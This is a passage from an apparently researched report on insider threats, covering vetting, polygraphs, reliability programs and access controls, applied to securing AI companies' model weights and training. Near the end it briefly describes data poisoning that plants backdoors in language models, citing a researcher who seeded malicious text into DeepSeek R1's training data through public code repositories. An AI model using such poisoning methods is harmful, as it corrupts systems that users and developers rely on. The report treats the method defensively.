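These lead times mostly reflect the gap between scheduled checks. If problems arise at random during a five-year cycle, a daily check will find them two and a half years early on average, which is almost exactly the Top Secret figure. Finding an arrest early is useful, but it is not the same as finding a spy. The government's 2026 metrics include the number of alerts but not the number of people who lost their access because of them.

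Most alerts concern crime, alcohol or drugs, often because of a drink-driving charge, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022). They don't reveal foreign relatives or overseas connections, which come up mainly in the questionnaire. They also wouldn't reveal that an engineer had copied a model or come to believe that it should be public.

Someone also has to review the alerts. The number of cases needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the average time to decide an alert ranged from about 15 days in one agency to 71 in another. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. An AI company with a few hundred people to watch would have far fewer alerts, but it would still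 need someone competent to review them.

### What spies' clearances show

Herbig records what clearance each of her 209 American spies held when the spying began.

| Clearance when spying began | Spies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, including access to specially restricted intelligence | 95 | 45% |
| Secret | 39 | 19% |
| Confidential | 4 | 2% |
| None | 62 | 30% |
| Unknown | 9 | 4% |

About two-thirds had therefore passed vetting. Many of the 62 without a clearance also depended on someone who had passed. Twenty-one worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and another 12 used secrets they had remembered or kept from an earlier job.

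The figures can't show that clearances don't work. A clearance provides the opportunity to spy, so most spies would have one even if vetting were excellent. For example, a million people might apply, of whom 100 would become spies if they got access. If investigators rejected 20,000 applicants, including 30 of the 100, every spy who then operated from inside would have a clearance. But the investigators would have prevented 30% of the spying, and a rejected applicant would have been about 21 times as likely as an accepted one to be one of the 100 (0.15% against 0.007%).

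Nobody knows how accurate vetting is, because the government never finds out what rejected applicants would have done. Low rates of spying among cleared people don't prove that vetting works, since hardly anyone would spy even without it. A fair test would give access to some of the people who failed vetting, which no government will do.

Vetting is probably much better at catching people who are already unsuitable than at predicting who will become so. For example, Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver $70,000 while he applied for American government jobs. He failed the State Department's entrance examination twice and then applied to the CIA, concealing the money, his Chinese contacts and a trip to China. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any secrets. When he applied, there were already facts that investigators could check his story against.

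A skilled intelligence service can defeat a background check. According to Herbig, Ana Montes travelled to Cuba on false passports, via Madrid and Prague, for training in March 1985, before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. A check of her own passport would not have shown the trip.

Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer with a Top Secret clearance, was working as a contractor in Hawaii when, at 59, he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student and gave her classified information. An investigation when he was young could hardly have predicted this. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he changed her name to a man's on the form. More than half of the spies who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 when they started, so many of them had probably had decades to change since their first job.

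Kelly concluded from cases like these that organisations doing sensitive work should assume that vetting has failed and an insider is already there. He mentioned people whose relationships or finances fall apart, and people who grow to hate an organisation once they see it from the inside.

### Polygraphs

Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test. A machine records the person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In the most common method, the examiner mixes questions about the matter at hand, such as spying, with vaguer ones that make almost everybody uneasy, such as whether they have ever betrayed a friend. In theory, a spy reacts more strongly to the question about spying and an honest person to the one about friends. But the machine measures arousal, which can come from fear as well as lying, and an honest person may well be frightened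 of a question that could end their career.

After the Wen Ho Lee case, the Energy Department began giving polygraph tests to scientists at its weapons laboratories. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, reviewed the evidence and found 57 studies good enough to use. Nearly all of them concerned specific incidents, such as a staged theft, and very few concerned employee screening. In these studies, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly.

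To show what this meant for screening, the council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent person. It thought real screening was probably less accurate. The percentages in the last two rows follow from its figures.

| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
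|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches most of the spies but has to investigate 16% of its staff, almost all of them innocent. With the lenient threshold, it accuses few innocent people but misses eight out of ten spies. Passing the lenient test barely lowers the chance that someone is a spy, from 0.1% to 0.08%. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

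Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while working for Moscow, and Montes passed one in 1994 after Cuban training that included practice tests. The council worried that agencies would relax other precautions for people who had passed, and Ames's case suggests that it was right to worry.

Researchers still disagree about how accurate polygraphs are. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed later work in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique* (2019) and concluded that the council's findings still held. Charles Honts and colleagues were more favourable in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (2021), which pooled 138 datasets. But this disagreement is largely about tests that ask about a known event. An AI company might learn something by asking a suspect about a file it had lost. Asking several hundred engineers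 whether they have ever betrayed the company is a much harder test, and nobody can check the results without knowing who has betrayed it.

The agencies reply that a polygraph can be useful even if its charts are unreliable, because it deters spies from applying and prompts people to confess. The council accepted that this was possible. In experiments, people admit to more when they believe a machine can expose their lies. An admission is also better evidence than a chart, because investigators can check it. However, the effect depends on people believing that the machine works, and trained agents are the least likely to believe that. Deterrence is nearly impossible to measure, and the polygraph probably deters some honest applicants too.

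### Integrity tests

US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on staff, but they can often use written integrity tests. Some include direct questions about theft, such as whether most people would steal if they could get away with it. Others measure traits such as dependability and self-control.

In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Deniz Ones and colleagues combined 665 results covering more than half a million people. They estimated a correlation of .47 between integrity test scores and misconduct at work, which is high for a psychological test. Many of the studies came from companies that sell the tests.

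Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues used stricter criteria in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012) and found a correlation of .32 between test scores and misconduct. The correlation was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only .15 when researchers used the employer's records. Ones and colleagues objected to the choice of studies and the statistical corrections. Employers' records miss most theft, so .15 may be too low. But self-reports have a worse problem for catching insiders, since someone who lies on the test will probably lie about the misconduct too.

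Even the middle figure, a correlation of .32, wouldn't help much. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 would betray the company, that scores follow a bell curve, and that betrayal is an extreme form of the misconduct these tests predict. The worst-scoring tenth of applicants would then include about 41% of those who would betray the company, but they would make up only 0.4% of that tenth. With a correlation of .15, the figures fall to about 22% and 0.2%. Rejecting that tenth might benefit a shop, where petty theft is common, but an AI company would reject hundreds of honest researchers for each person who would betray it. A planted agent would also know which answers to give.

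### North Korean remote workers

All of these methods assume that the applicant is the person named on the form. North Korea has exploited this assumption by placing programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Their wages help fund the government, and some have also stolen data. An accomplice in the United States usually receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, often beside dozens of others in a "laptop farm", so that the worker seems to log in from inside the country. In 2025 an American court sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at 309 American companies.

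An ordinary background check can make identity fraud easier, because a search on a stolen identity returns the victim's clean record. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after a background check and four video interviews, in which his future colleagues suspected nothing. He had used a real American's identity and a photograph altered with AI. The company's security software raised an alarm as soon as his new laptop began to load malware.

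Fairly simple checks can catch these workers. An employer can require new staff to collect their laptop in person and show original identity documents, and compare their face with a recording of the interview. It can telephone former employers on numbers it has found itself. After hiring, it can look for remote-control software on the laptop, or for several employees logging in from one address. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken said it had exposed a suspected North Korean applicant partly by asking him to hold up his identity card and recommend restaurants in the city where he claimed to live.

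These checks work better than a polygraph because they test whether applicants are who they say they are, which nearly all honest engineers can show in person. They should suit an AI company particularly well, since it can insist on meeting the few hundred people with access to its weights. They would not stop an agent who applies under her own name with a real degree.

### Proposals to clear AI lab staff

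The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against threats including insiders, but it did not propose compulsory clearances. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, went further and recommended adapting government background checks for staff who handle model weights, training data or new methods. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked this measure tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

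The agenda says the government could either extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or run a tailored investigation that borrows parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever somebody gained more access. Among other projects, the agenda suggests that DCSA help AI companies qualify as cleared facilities, and that lawmakers build on a section of the 2026 defence authorisation act about the security of AI systems that the Pentagon buys.

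One argument for this is that commercial checks, according to the agenda, typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they can't show whether an applicant is vulnerable to blackmail or has worrying foreign contacts. The criticism is fair, but one of the agenda's two main examples is weaker than it looks. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years before a Chinese company offered him a job, so a clearance investigation when he was hired might have found nothing. Later checks on his travel and outside work would have been more likely to reveal something.

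Capacity is probably not a serious obstacle. Clearing 2,000 AI staff would add only about 1.4% to the Top Secret investigations that DCSA did in 2025. The agency's competence is more of a worry. Overbaugh, who was its acting director, told Congress in February 2026 that earlier leaders had given an overly optimistic picture and that weak oversight had allowed the agency to fail. He did not expect it to finish its reforms until 2028.

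A formal clearance would also exclude many of the people who do the work, because only American citizens are eligible for access to classified information. The agenda warns that overly strict vetting could slow research, make companies less attractive to talented staff and leave them dependent on too few people. Such dependence is also a security risk, because a company with only two cleared engineers on a system can't easily suspend one of them. The tailored version avoids the citizenship rule, but it would raise the question of how much weight to give foreign relatives.

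Clearances would also give the government power over who works at AI companies. It could, for example, withdraw the clearance of a researcher who criticises its AI policy. At the NISPPAC meeting in March 2026, an industry representative complained that companies had received no guidance on executive orders issued since January 2025, including on the removal of clearances from former intelligence officials who sat on company boards.

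The guidelines also fit some AI insiders badly. Adjudicators look closely at debt, but a researcher with millions of dollars in shares may have none, and sudden wealth would not stand out among colleagues who are also rich. The guideline on allegiance concerns loyalty to the United States, so a patriotic engineer who would leak a model to stop what he saw as a catastrophe could pass it without lying.

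A better argument for clearing at least a few people is that the government could then share secret intelligence with them. Sources inside a foreign service or intercepted messages exposed several of the best-known spies, and governments keep such evidence secret. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service had recruited someone at an AI company, it would need a person there whom it could legally tell. A handful of cleared security officers would be enough, so the company would not have to put every researcher through the clearance process.

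## Reliability programs for nuclear and pathogen workers

Someone with a security clearance may go for months without any official thinking about them, unless a database raises an alert. For a few especially dangerous jobs, such as handling nuclear weapons, the US government adds a personnel reliability program. An official certifies each person as fit for the job, supervisors and coworkers watch for problems, and the official removes anyone whose fitness is in doubt. These programs look for more than disloyalty, because a drunk or confused technician can also cause a disaster.

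### From certification to return

In the military's nuclear program, the certifying official starts with the investigation already done for the nominee's clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the official then reviews the nominee's personnel and health records, checks their qualifications and interviews them. Everyone selected must accept drug testing, and people in some nuclear command and control posts also face random polygraphs. After certification, the official and others must keep the person's behavior and performance under "frequent and consistent" observation.

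The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, has its own Human Reliability Program. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes a supervisor's review and a medical assessment before certification and every year afterwards. Under the program's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, workers must be certified before they start the work and recertified at least every 12 months. Participants must also sign releases and waivers. According to the department's *Human Reliability Program*, the continuous evaluation is meant to identify people whose judgement may be impaired by illness, drugs, alcohol or anything else that raises a safety or security concern.

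Members of reliability programs usually also have to report their own problems and those of their peers, and there are penalties for people who don't comply, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government.

When a worker's behaviour suggests a risk, the Department of Energy takes them off their duties while it reviews the case, which it calls an interim precaution and not a final judgement. Employees can contest a removal unrelated to security through a formal procedure, while security concerns go through the clearance process. Similarly, under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), losing certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for disciplinary action. People who lose certification can also requalify, and U.S.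 Army rules cover requests even from those who have since moved to a command with no such program.

A certifying official therefore has a much easier job than a counterintelligence investigator. The official only has to decide whether someone should be near a warhead this month, and can say no without accusing them of anything. Officials could have denied Robert Hanssen and Jack Teixeira access to secrets on the same basis.

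### Four sets of rules

Nuclear power plants and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have their own rules on worker reliability. The table gives the main features of each system, with the pathogen rules as of 2009.

| Who is covered | Checks before access | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Military staff and contractors in nuclear weapons posts | Clearance investigation, health and personnel records, interview | Frequent observation, drug tests, random polygraphs for some |
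| Energy Department staff with access to certain nuclear materials and facilities | Supervisor's review, medical assessment, counterintelligence evaluation for some | Review and assessment repeated every year, removal during any inquiry |
| Nuclear power plant workers with unescorted access | Screening, which routinely includes psychological tests | Coworkers must report suspicious behaviour |
| Laboratory staff with unescorted access to listed pathogens | Fingerprints and searches of federal databases | Full check every five years, database searches about every six months, notice of arrests |

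The pathogen rules were unusual in relying almost entirely on records. They barred people in set categories, such as those under indictment for a serious crime, unlawful drug users, and people a court had committed to a mental institution. In 2012 the government tightened the rules for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and required laboratories to assess whether staff were suitable before they got access and while they had it.

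### What a removal means

Some programs report every year on the workers they remove. A long list of removals doesn't prove that a program catches malicious insiders, because it can include people removed for drinking or illness. Almost none of these people would have harmed anyone on purpose, though removing them may well prevent accidents.

A program can still remove some untrustworthy insiders by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it permanently removes 4% of its members each year for drinking, drug use, illness or poor work, and never considers loyalty. An insider with an average risk of these problems would have an 18% chance of losing access within five years (1 − 0.96⁵). If angry saboteurs were three times as likely to be removed each year, their chance would be 47% (1 − 0.88⁵). A sober, healthy and hard-working spy like Ana Montes would probably have a lower chance than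 the average employee.

The removal rate is also hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that staff are reliable, standards are lax or people hide their problems well. NSABB learned that fewer than 1% of applicants for access to listed pathogens fell into a barred category. It took this as a sign that institutions were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the check deterred them from applying. But the categories were so narrow that few working scientists would have fallen into them anyway. For example, a researcher could have passed even if his psychiatrist thought he might kill someone, as long as no court had committed him.

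### Bruce Ivins

That example resembles a real case. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died of an overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him.

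In 2009 a federal judge authorised a group of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study his medical records. As CBS News reported in *Panel*, this Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel found a long history of mental illness that began before the institute hired him. The panel thought this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance and so kept him away from anthrax. It is doubtful that being denied a clearance would have kept him away, because according to WUSF (2008), scientists who studied anthrax before the anthrax letters did not need a clearance to work with it.

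Therapists knew the most about Ivins. Several who treated him before 2001 did not know that he had a clearance and would have advised against one, according to the panel's numbered findings, reproduced in Lake (2012). The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 eventually recommended committing him to hospital because he seemed likely to kill himself or someone else, yet continued to say that he should have full access to agents such as anthrax. In July 2008 another therapist, Jean Duley, told a court that he had bought a gun and planned to kill his coworkers. She also said he had claimed in therapy to have tried to poison several people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Therapist says Ivins was planning to kill*.

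Colleagues saw a different man, who juggled at children's parties and wrote clever poems for people who were leaving. A former supervisor, Bruce Adamovicz, said it was very difficult to imagine him as violent, according to CBS News' *Anthrax Suspect "Homicidal"*. In interviews summarised in the FBI's internal memo *Amerithrax* (2006), many coworkers called him odd but generally a "good" guy who was competent and liked to joke. None of them mentioned seeing him do anything unusual.

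There had been signs at work, though. Emptywheel's *Anthrax Investigation Timeline* quotes an email of 16 October 2001 in which a coworker called Ivins "an absolute manic basket case". The anthrax letters were in the news, so an anthrax specialist had an innocent reason to be frantic. Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation* reports that in December he secretly tested for spores outside his secure laboratory and did not report it promptly, and that the Army found out. In the last months of his career, many colleagues saw him decline and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall. The panel criticised them for not reporting what they saw.

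The officials responsible for vetting Ivins had better evidence than his colleagues but did not use it. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he had named a psychiatrist he saw before he was hired and had signed several waivers of his medical privacy. Investigators never interviewed her or read her records. On clearance forms, he put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him why. According to panel member Ronald Schouten's account on the website of the nuclear security organisation NTI, officials also failed to read letters from Ivins's therapists because the letters were too long and hard to decipher.

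Ivins's institute adopted an Army "biosurety" program in 2003, according to *Many Had Access to Anthrax at Fort Detrick Because of Spotty Security* (2014). Surety programs normally include reliability checks on staff. The military still granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, and he kept his access to the strain used in the letters for about four years after the program was adopted. The Army withdrew his access in November 2007 because the FBI had raided his house.

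### Doubts about the case against him

Ivins never stood trial, and some people who knew him or the evidence doubt that he was guilty. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators ruled him out. After an 18-month review, a National Research Council committee found the laboratory evidence against Ivins consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated", according to The Washington Times (2011). The geneticist Claire Fraser-Liggett, whose team helped trace the spores to a flask that Ivins controlled, considered the science very solid but told PBS she was not convinced that the government had proved its case (*Claire Fraser-Liggett*, 2011).

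Other researchers could also have taken anthrax from the flask. According to the FBI's memo, anyone doing research with access to the laboratory suites could open the freezers, and nobody had to sign samples in or out. The people interviewed also believed that others would have noticed anyone drying anthrax into a powder. If they were right, the case that Ivins made the letters is weaker, but if he did make the powder there, they had badly overestimated how noticeable the work would be.

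The panel was not entirely independent either. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI on the investigation, according to CBS News. An article in The Hospitalist, *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, objected to treating his psychological history as evidence that he sent the letters. The panel also knew the outcome, so it risked hindsight bias. The decline that it blamed colleagues for ignoring happened as the FBI increasingly focused on Ivins, and that pressure might have caused a similar decline in an innocent man.

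The criticism of the screening applies whether or not he was guilty, because an institute that held anthrax should have wanted to know that a psychiatrist thought one of its scientists might kill somebody.

### Whether the programs prevent harm

NSABB finished its report two years before the panel published, and nobody had briefed it on how the institute had screened Ivins. It found little evidence that any of the usual components of a reliability program could identify insiders whom existing background checks missed. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but NSABB thought identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for researchers, because the finances of graduate students and tenured professors differ so much. There was also no objective way to decide from the results of any assessment whether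 someone was reliable.

NSABB therefore advised against a compulsory national program. It feared that talented young scientists would choose other fields or that the research would move abroad. It also thought that cutting researchers off from their peers might increase the insider risk. It preferred better database checks, attentive laboratory leaders and a culture in which reporting a colleague did not count as snitching. The experts it consulted often recommended strong leadership as the best protection, but NSABB had no more evidence for this than for the tests it rejected.

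The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009) reached a similar assessment in the same month but made a different recommendation. It concluded that insiders were hard to detect even with extensive monitoring of their mental state, and that an insider could probably smuggle a pathogen out despite any defences. It still advised the military to keep its reliability program for biological laboratories, adapted to their work. The board's task force had six weeks and relied on briefings and visits, without directly observing staff's daily behaviour. Culp (2013) criticised other panels for sparing pathogen researchers the measures that nuclear workers accept, such as random drug tests and yearly psychological assessments.

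None of these reviews compared similar workplaces with and without a reliability program, so none can show that the programs prevent sabotage or theft. A fair comparison would be very hard to arrange. If one worker in 10,000 attacked their workplace each year, and a good program halved this rate, researchers who followed 10,000 people in each group for ten years would expect ten attacks without the program and five with it. With only 15 attacks, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the program had no effect. NSABB did ask institutions that adopted extra measures to monitor the costs and effects of those measures, which could at least reveal whether good researchers were leaving.

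### "Not in my organization"

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw ten lessons from past failures. The first is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. They argue that organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite easily make this mistake, because managers keep praising everyone's loyalty to maintain morale. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, expect some employees to steal. A leading AI company hires a small share of its applicants and often tells them that the work is historic, so it seems more likely to view its staff as an intelligence agency does than as a casino does.

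Bunn and Sagan also warn of the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like must be trustworthy. One of the two bodyguards who assassinated the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her favourite. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. The case argues more strongly against trusting people because we like them than it does for judging them by group, since moving guards on the basis of religion would have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect.

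The case of Nidal Hasan bears on whether supervisors and peers will do what a reliability program asks of them. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. All of his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon be someone else's responsibility. Soldiers call passing a person on in this way "packaged for export". An Energy Department supervisor who fills in a yearly review may be tempted to overlook problems for similar reasons.

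Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told some fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members reported him. He was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan do not suggest that he harmed any of the plants. His coworkers may have taken the remark for a bad joke, but it was a much clearer warning than most insiders give.

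Peer observation also assumes that the peer is honest. About 10% of the cases in one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite involved a conspiracy, yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Reliability programs can also miss coercion. In 2004, robbers held the families of two bank managers in Northern Ireland and forced the managers to help empty a vault that only two people together could open. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.) A reliability program would have found nothing wrong with two dependable managers the day before, when their families were still safe.

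The guide's main advice is to test defences realistically instead of assuming they work, but realistic tests are hard to run. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the company that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards got excellent scores and the company received bonuses. The guide is a collection of failures, so it can't show how often such defences succeed, but it does show that a program can formally exist for years while doing little.

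### Hiding illness and debt

People who could lose their job over an illness or a debt have a good reason to hide it. Concealment is probably the most serious side effect of reliability programs, because people who hide a problem get no help with it and become easier to blackmail. Ivins's incomplete medical forms are one example, but nobody knows how common concealment is, because successful cases never appear in the records.

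Programs use drug tests, medical examinations and access to records to make it harder for workers to hide problems. The Ivins panel also recommended that employees consent to the release of their complete medical records as a condition of access, that reviewers interview the clinicians who had treated them, and that a clinician with no connection to the patient make the final assessment. One of Lake's readers objected that an employer who wants mentally ill staff to seek treatment must respect their confidentiality. Complete records might well have exposed Ivins, but an engineer who knows that the company will read them may never see a psychiatrist, leaving no record of an illness.

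Programs also try to make honesty less risky for workers by treating removal as a precaution, offering a hearing and letting people return. NSABB argued that fairness and confidentiality would encourage people to report themselves and each other, and pointed out that most worrying behaviour is a temporary reaction to something like a divorce or a death in the family. Quick decisions probably help too, because a month's suspension is easier to risk than a year's. The Department of the Air Force revised its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* partly so that certifying officials could decide more efficiently. These ideas are sensible, but their effect on honesty is as untested as the rest of the program.

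### What a research company could copy

An AI company could adopt the basic structure without any special legal powers. It could list the jobs that give access to weights or training, certify each person who holds one, and recertify them every year. The certifying official should come from outside the person's team, since a manager who depends on an engineer has the same reasons Hasan's superiors had to write a favorable review. The company could also suspend access as a precaution, not as discipline.

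Other features depend on government authority. Most private companies are barred from using polygraphs, and disability law limits the medical questions that employers may ask. NSABB noted that state and local laws may also restrict credit checks. The armed forces can order people into other work, and soldiers, unlike AI researchers, cannot resign and join a rival the following week. Private companies run quite demanding programs at nuclear power plants, but they do so because a regulator requires the same of every plant. An AI company that acted alone might lose staff to competitors that ask fewer questions.

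NSABB's objections to copying the nuclear model apply only partly to AI. It noted that dangerous pathogens grow from tiny samples, so an inventory may never show that some are missing. Reviewers from Sandia National Laboratories made the same criticism of Ivins's institute, according to PBS's *Secret Reports*. Model weights have this weakness too, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. But most of the pathogens also occur in nature, which limits how much a laboratory can achieve by watching its staff. This limit doesn't apply to an unreleased model, whose weights exist only where the company has put them. NSABB also worried about open university research, an objection that applies less to AI companies because they already keep their best models secret.

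An AI company could do better than the military at returning people to their jobs after removing them from sensitive work. Offering them temporary work elsewhere on full pay should make colleagues readier to report a struggling engineer, and engineers readier to report their own drinking or debts. The company could write this promise into engineers' contracts and have it cover their shares as well as their pay. It can afford to do this for a few hundred people. Engineers who don't believe the promise will go on hiding their problems.

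## Access limits and activity monitoring at AI labs

Vetting and reliability programs help a company decide whom to trust. Access limits depend much less on that decision because they restrict everyone, including an insider every colleague likes. RAND published detailed recommendations for AI companies in 2024, mainly about preventing weight theft.

### Fewer people, for less time

At the security level meant to stop an ordinary insider, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Other staff could use the model but not read its weights.

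Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights can lower insider risk more than screening them. Suppose that 1,000 people can copy the weights and that one person in 1,000 is an untrustworthy insider, so the expected number of insiders is 1. A screen that catches 30% of insiders lowers this to 0.7. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 lowers it to 0.05, and doing both lowers it to 0.035. Cutting access also avoids false accusations, whereas screening all 1,000 people with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 innocent people.

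The example assumes that the remaining 50 people are no more likely to be insiders than the original 1,000. In practice, attackers who could have recruited any of the 1,000 will concentrate on those 50. Even so, cutting access reduces risk more than screening does unless each remaining person becomes more than 14 times as likely to be an insider (0.7 / 0.05). An increase that large is conceivable if foreign intelligence services targeted most insiders. It is less plausible for employees who act out of anger or conviction, since shrinking the group doesn't make them more common in it. The company can also spend far more on vetting each of 50 people than each of 1,000.

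Limiting access to model weights works only if the company counts everyone who effectively has access, including people who can grant permissions or edit the code that enforces them. Such limits also do nothing about people who can tamper with training but can't copy the finished weights.

When a company reduces the number of people who can read the model weights, other researchers have to wait for someone who can, and the company comes to depend on fewer people. RAND argues that better ways of using the weights without reading them can ease this trade-off.

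RAND also recommends that nobody have permanent access. People would have to renew their permissions, and a company could go further by granting access for one task and a few days at a time. If 50 people are eligible but each needs access a tenth of the time, only about five have it on an average day. Expiry also removes forgotten permissions, like those that let former employees back into their employers' systems in a quarter of the American sabotage cases. Granting access by task gives investigators a stated purpose to compare with what the person did. Temporary access is a weaker defence against an insider whose job regularly requires access, because that person can wait for the next legitimate task. For researchers, the main drawback is delay, which matters most when a training run fails at night and nobody is awake to approve a request.

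### Keeping the weights inside

Most people who work with a model don't need to see its weights, the numbers it consists of. RAND therefore recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through interfaces that make them hard to copy. For ordinary use, the interface would only accept and return text. Researchers who fine-tune a model could use a somewhat richer interface that the security team has reviewed. Those who need complete freedom would work in a room with no outside connections, and guards would check that no storage devices entered or left.

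This would prevent the simplest kind of theft, in which someone with permission to read a file copies it. But RAND notes that many existing ways of working rely on full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Limiting access would therefore hinder some people trying to make models safer.

Companies sometimes need to copy weights, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND would require several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Two-person approval stops an insider who acts alone and can't persuade anyone else that the copy is necessary. It can fail if the approvers conspire, if somebody threatens them both, or if the second person believes a false explanation. The delay is easy to accept because such copies should be rare.

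Another control, confidential computing, protects the weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, which creates and keeps the key. That part runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and the code can output the model's answers but not its weights. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights. The protection depends on the approved code being secure, so whoever approves that code becomes an important target. Confidential computing also can't help if somebody tampered with the model before the company encrypted it. Researchers lose flexibility because new code that uses the weights needs approval first.

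RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was worth pursuing, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for full commercial use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. In 2026, the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance on a list of work still to be done, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

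Companies can also cap how much data leaves the system holding the weights. This takes advantage of the size of frontier models, which can exceed a terabyte. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so one person would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte. RAND advises leaving a margin of at least a factor of ten, since part of a model or a compressed version might still be dangerous. With a tenfold margin, the theft would still take about eight years. RAND would also limit how many people receive this allowance.

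A cap on outgoing data does nothing to stop tampering, and it is a poor defence for secrets that fit in a short document. The files Linwei Ding took from Google would have been tiny compared with a frontier model's weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought companies could impose them without hindering legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

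### Reviewing changes to training

According to Banerjee and Aarne, no guide to protecting models from tampering is comparable to RAND's work on model theft. They recommend strict access controls for the systems used in training, logs that nobody can alter, and auditable records of a model's training data and where that data came from.

Software companies already use code review, in which one engineer proposes a change and another has to approve it. RAND would require at least two people to approve any update to code that affects the security of the weights, with no way to bypass the rule. At a higher security level, it would also require a wait of at least 24 hours, so that several people could see the change and block it. A company could apply the same rules to the code, data and settings of its main training runs.

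Review fails when the reviewer doesn't understand the change or doesn't read it carefully. A day's wait would also be too slow for researchers who try dozens of small experiments a week, so the delay probably makes sense only for models the company intends to use or sell.

Nobody can read all the training data, however, and the few hundred malicious documents that can plant a backdoor would be hidden among many millions. Keeping records of where the data came from is more practical. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher got malicious text into the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing it in public code repositories. Good records would not necessarily have kept the text out, but they could help a company trace it and remove everything else from the same source. If the company discovered an untrustworthy insider, it would also know from the records which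 data that person had added.

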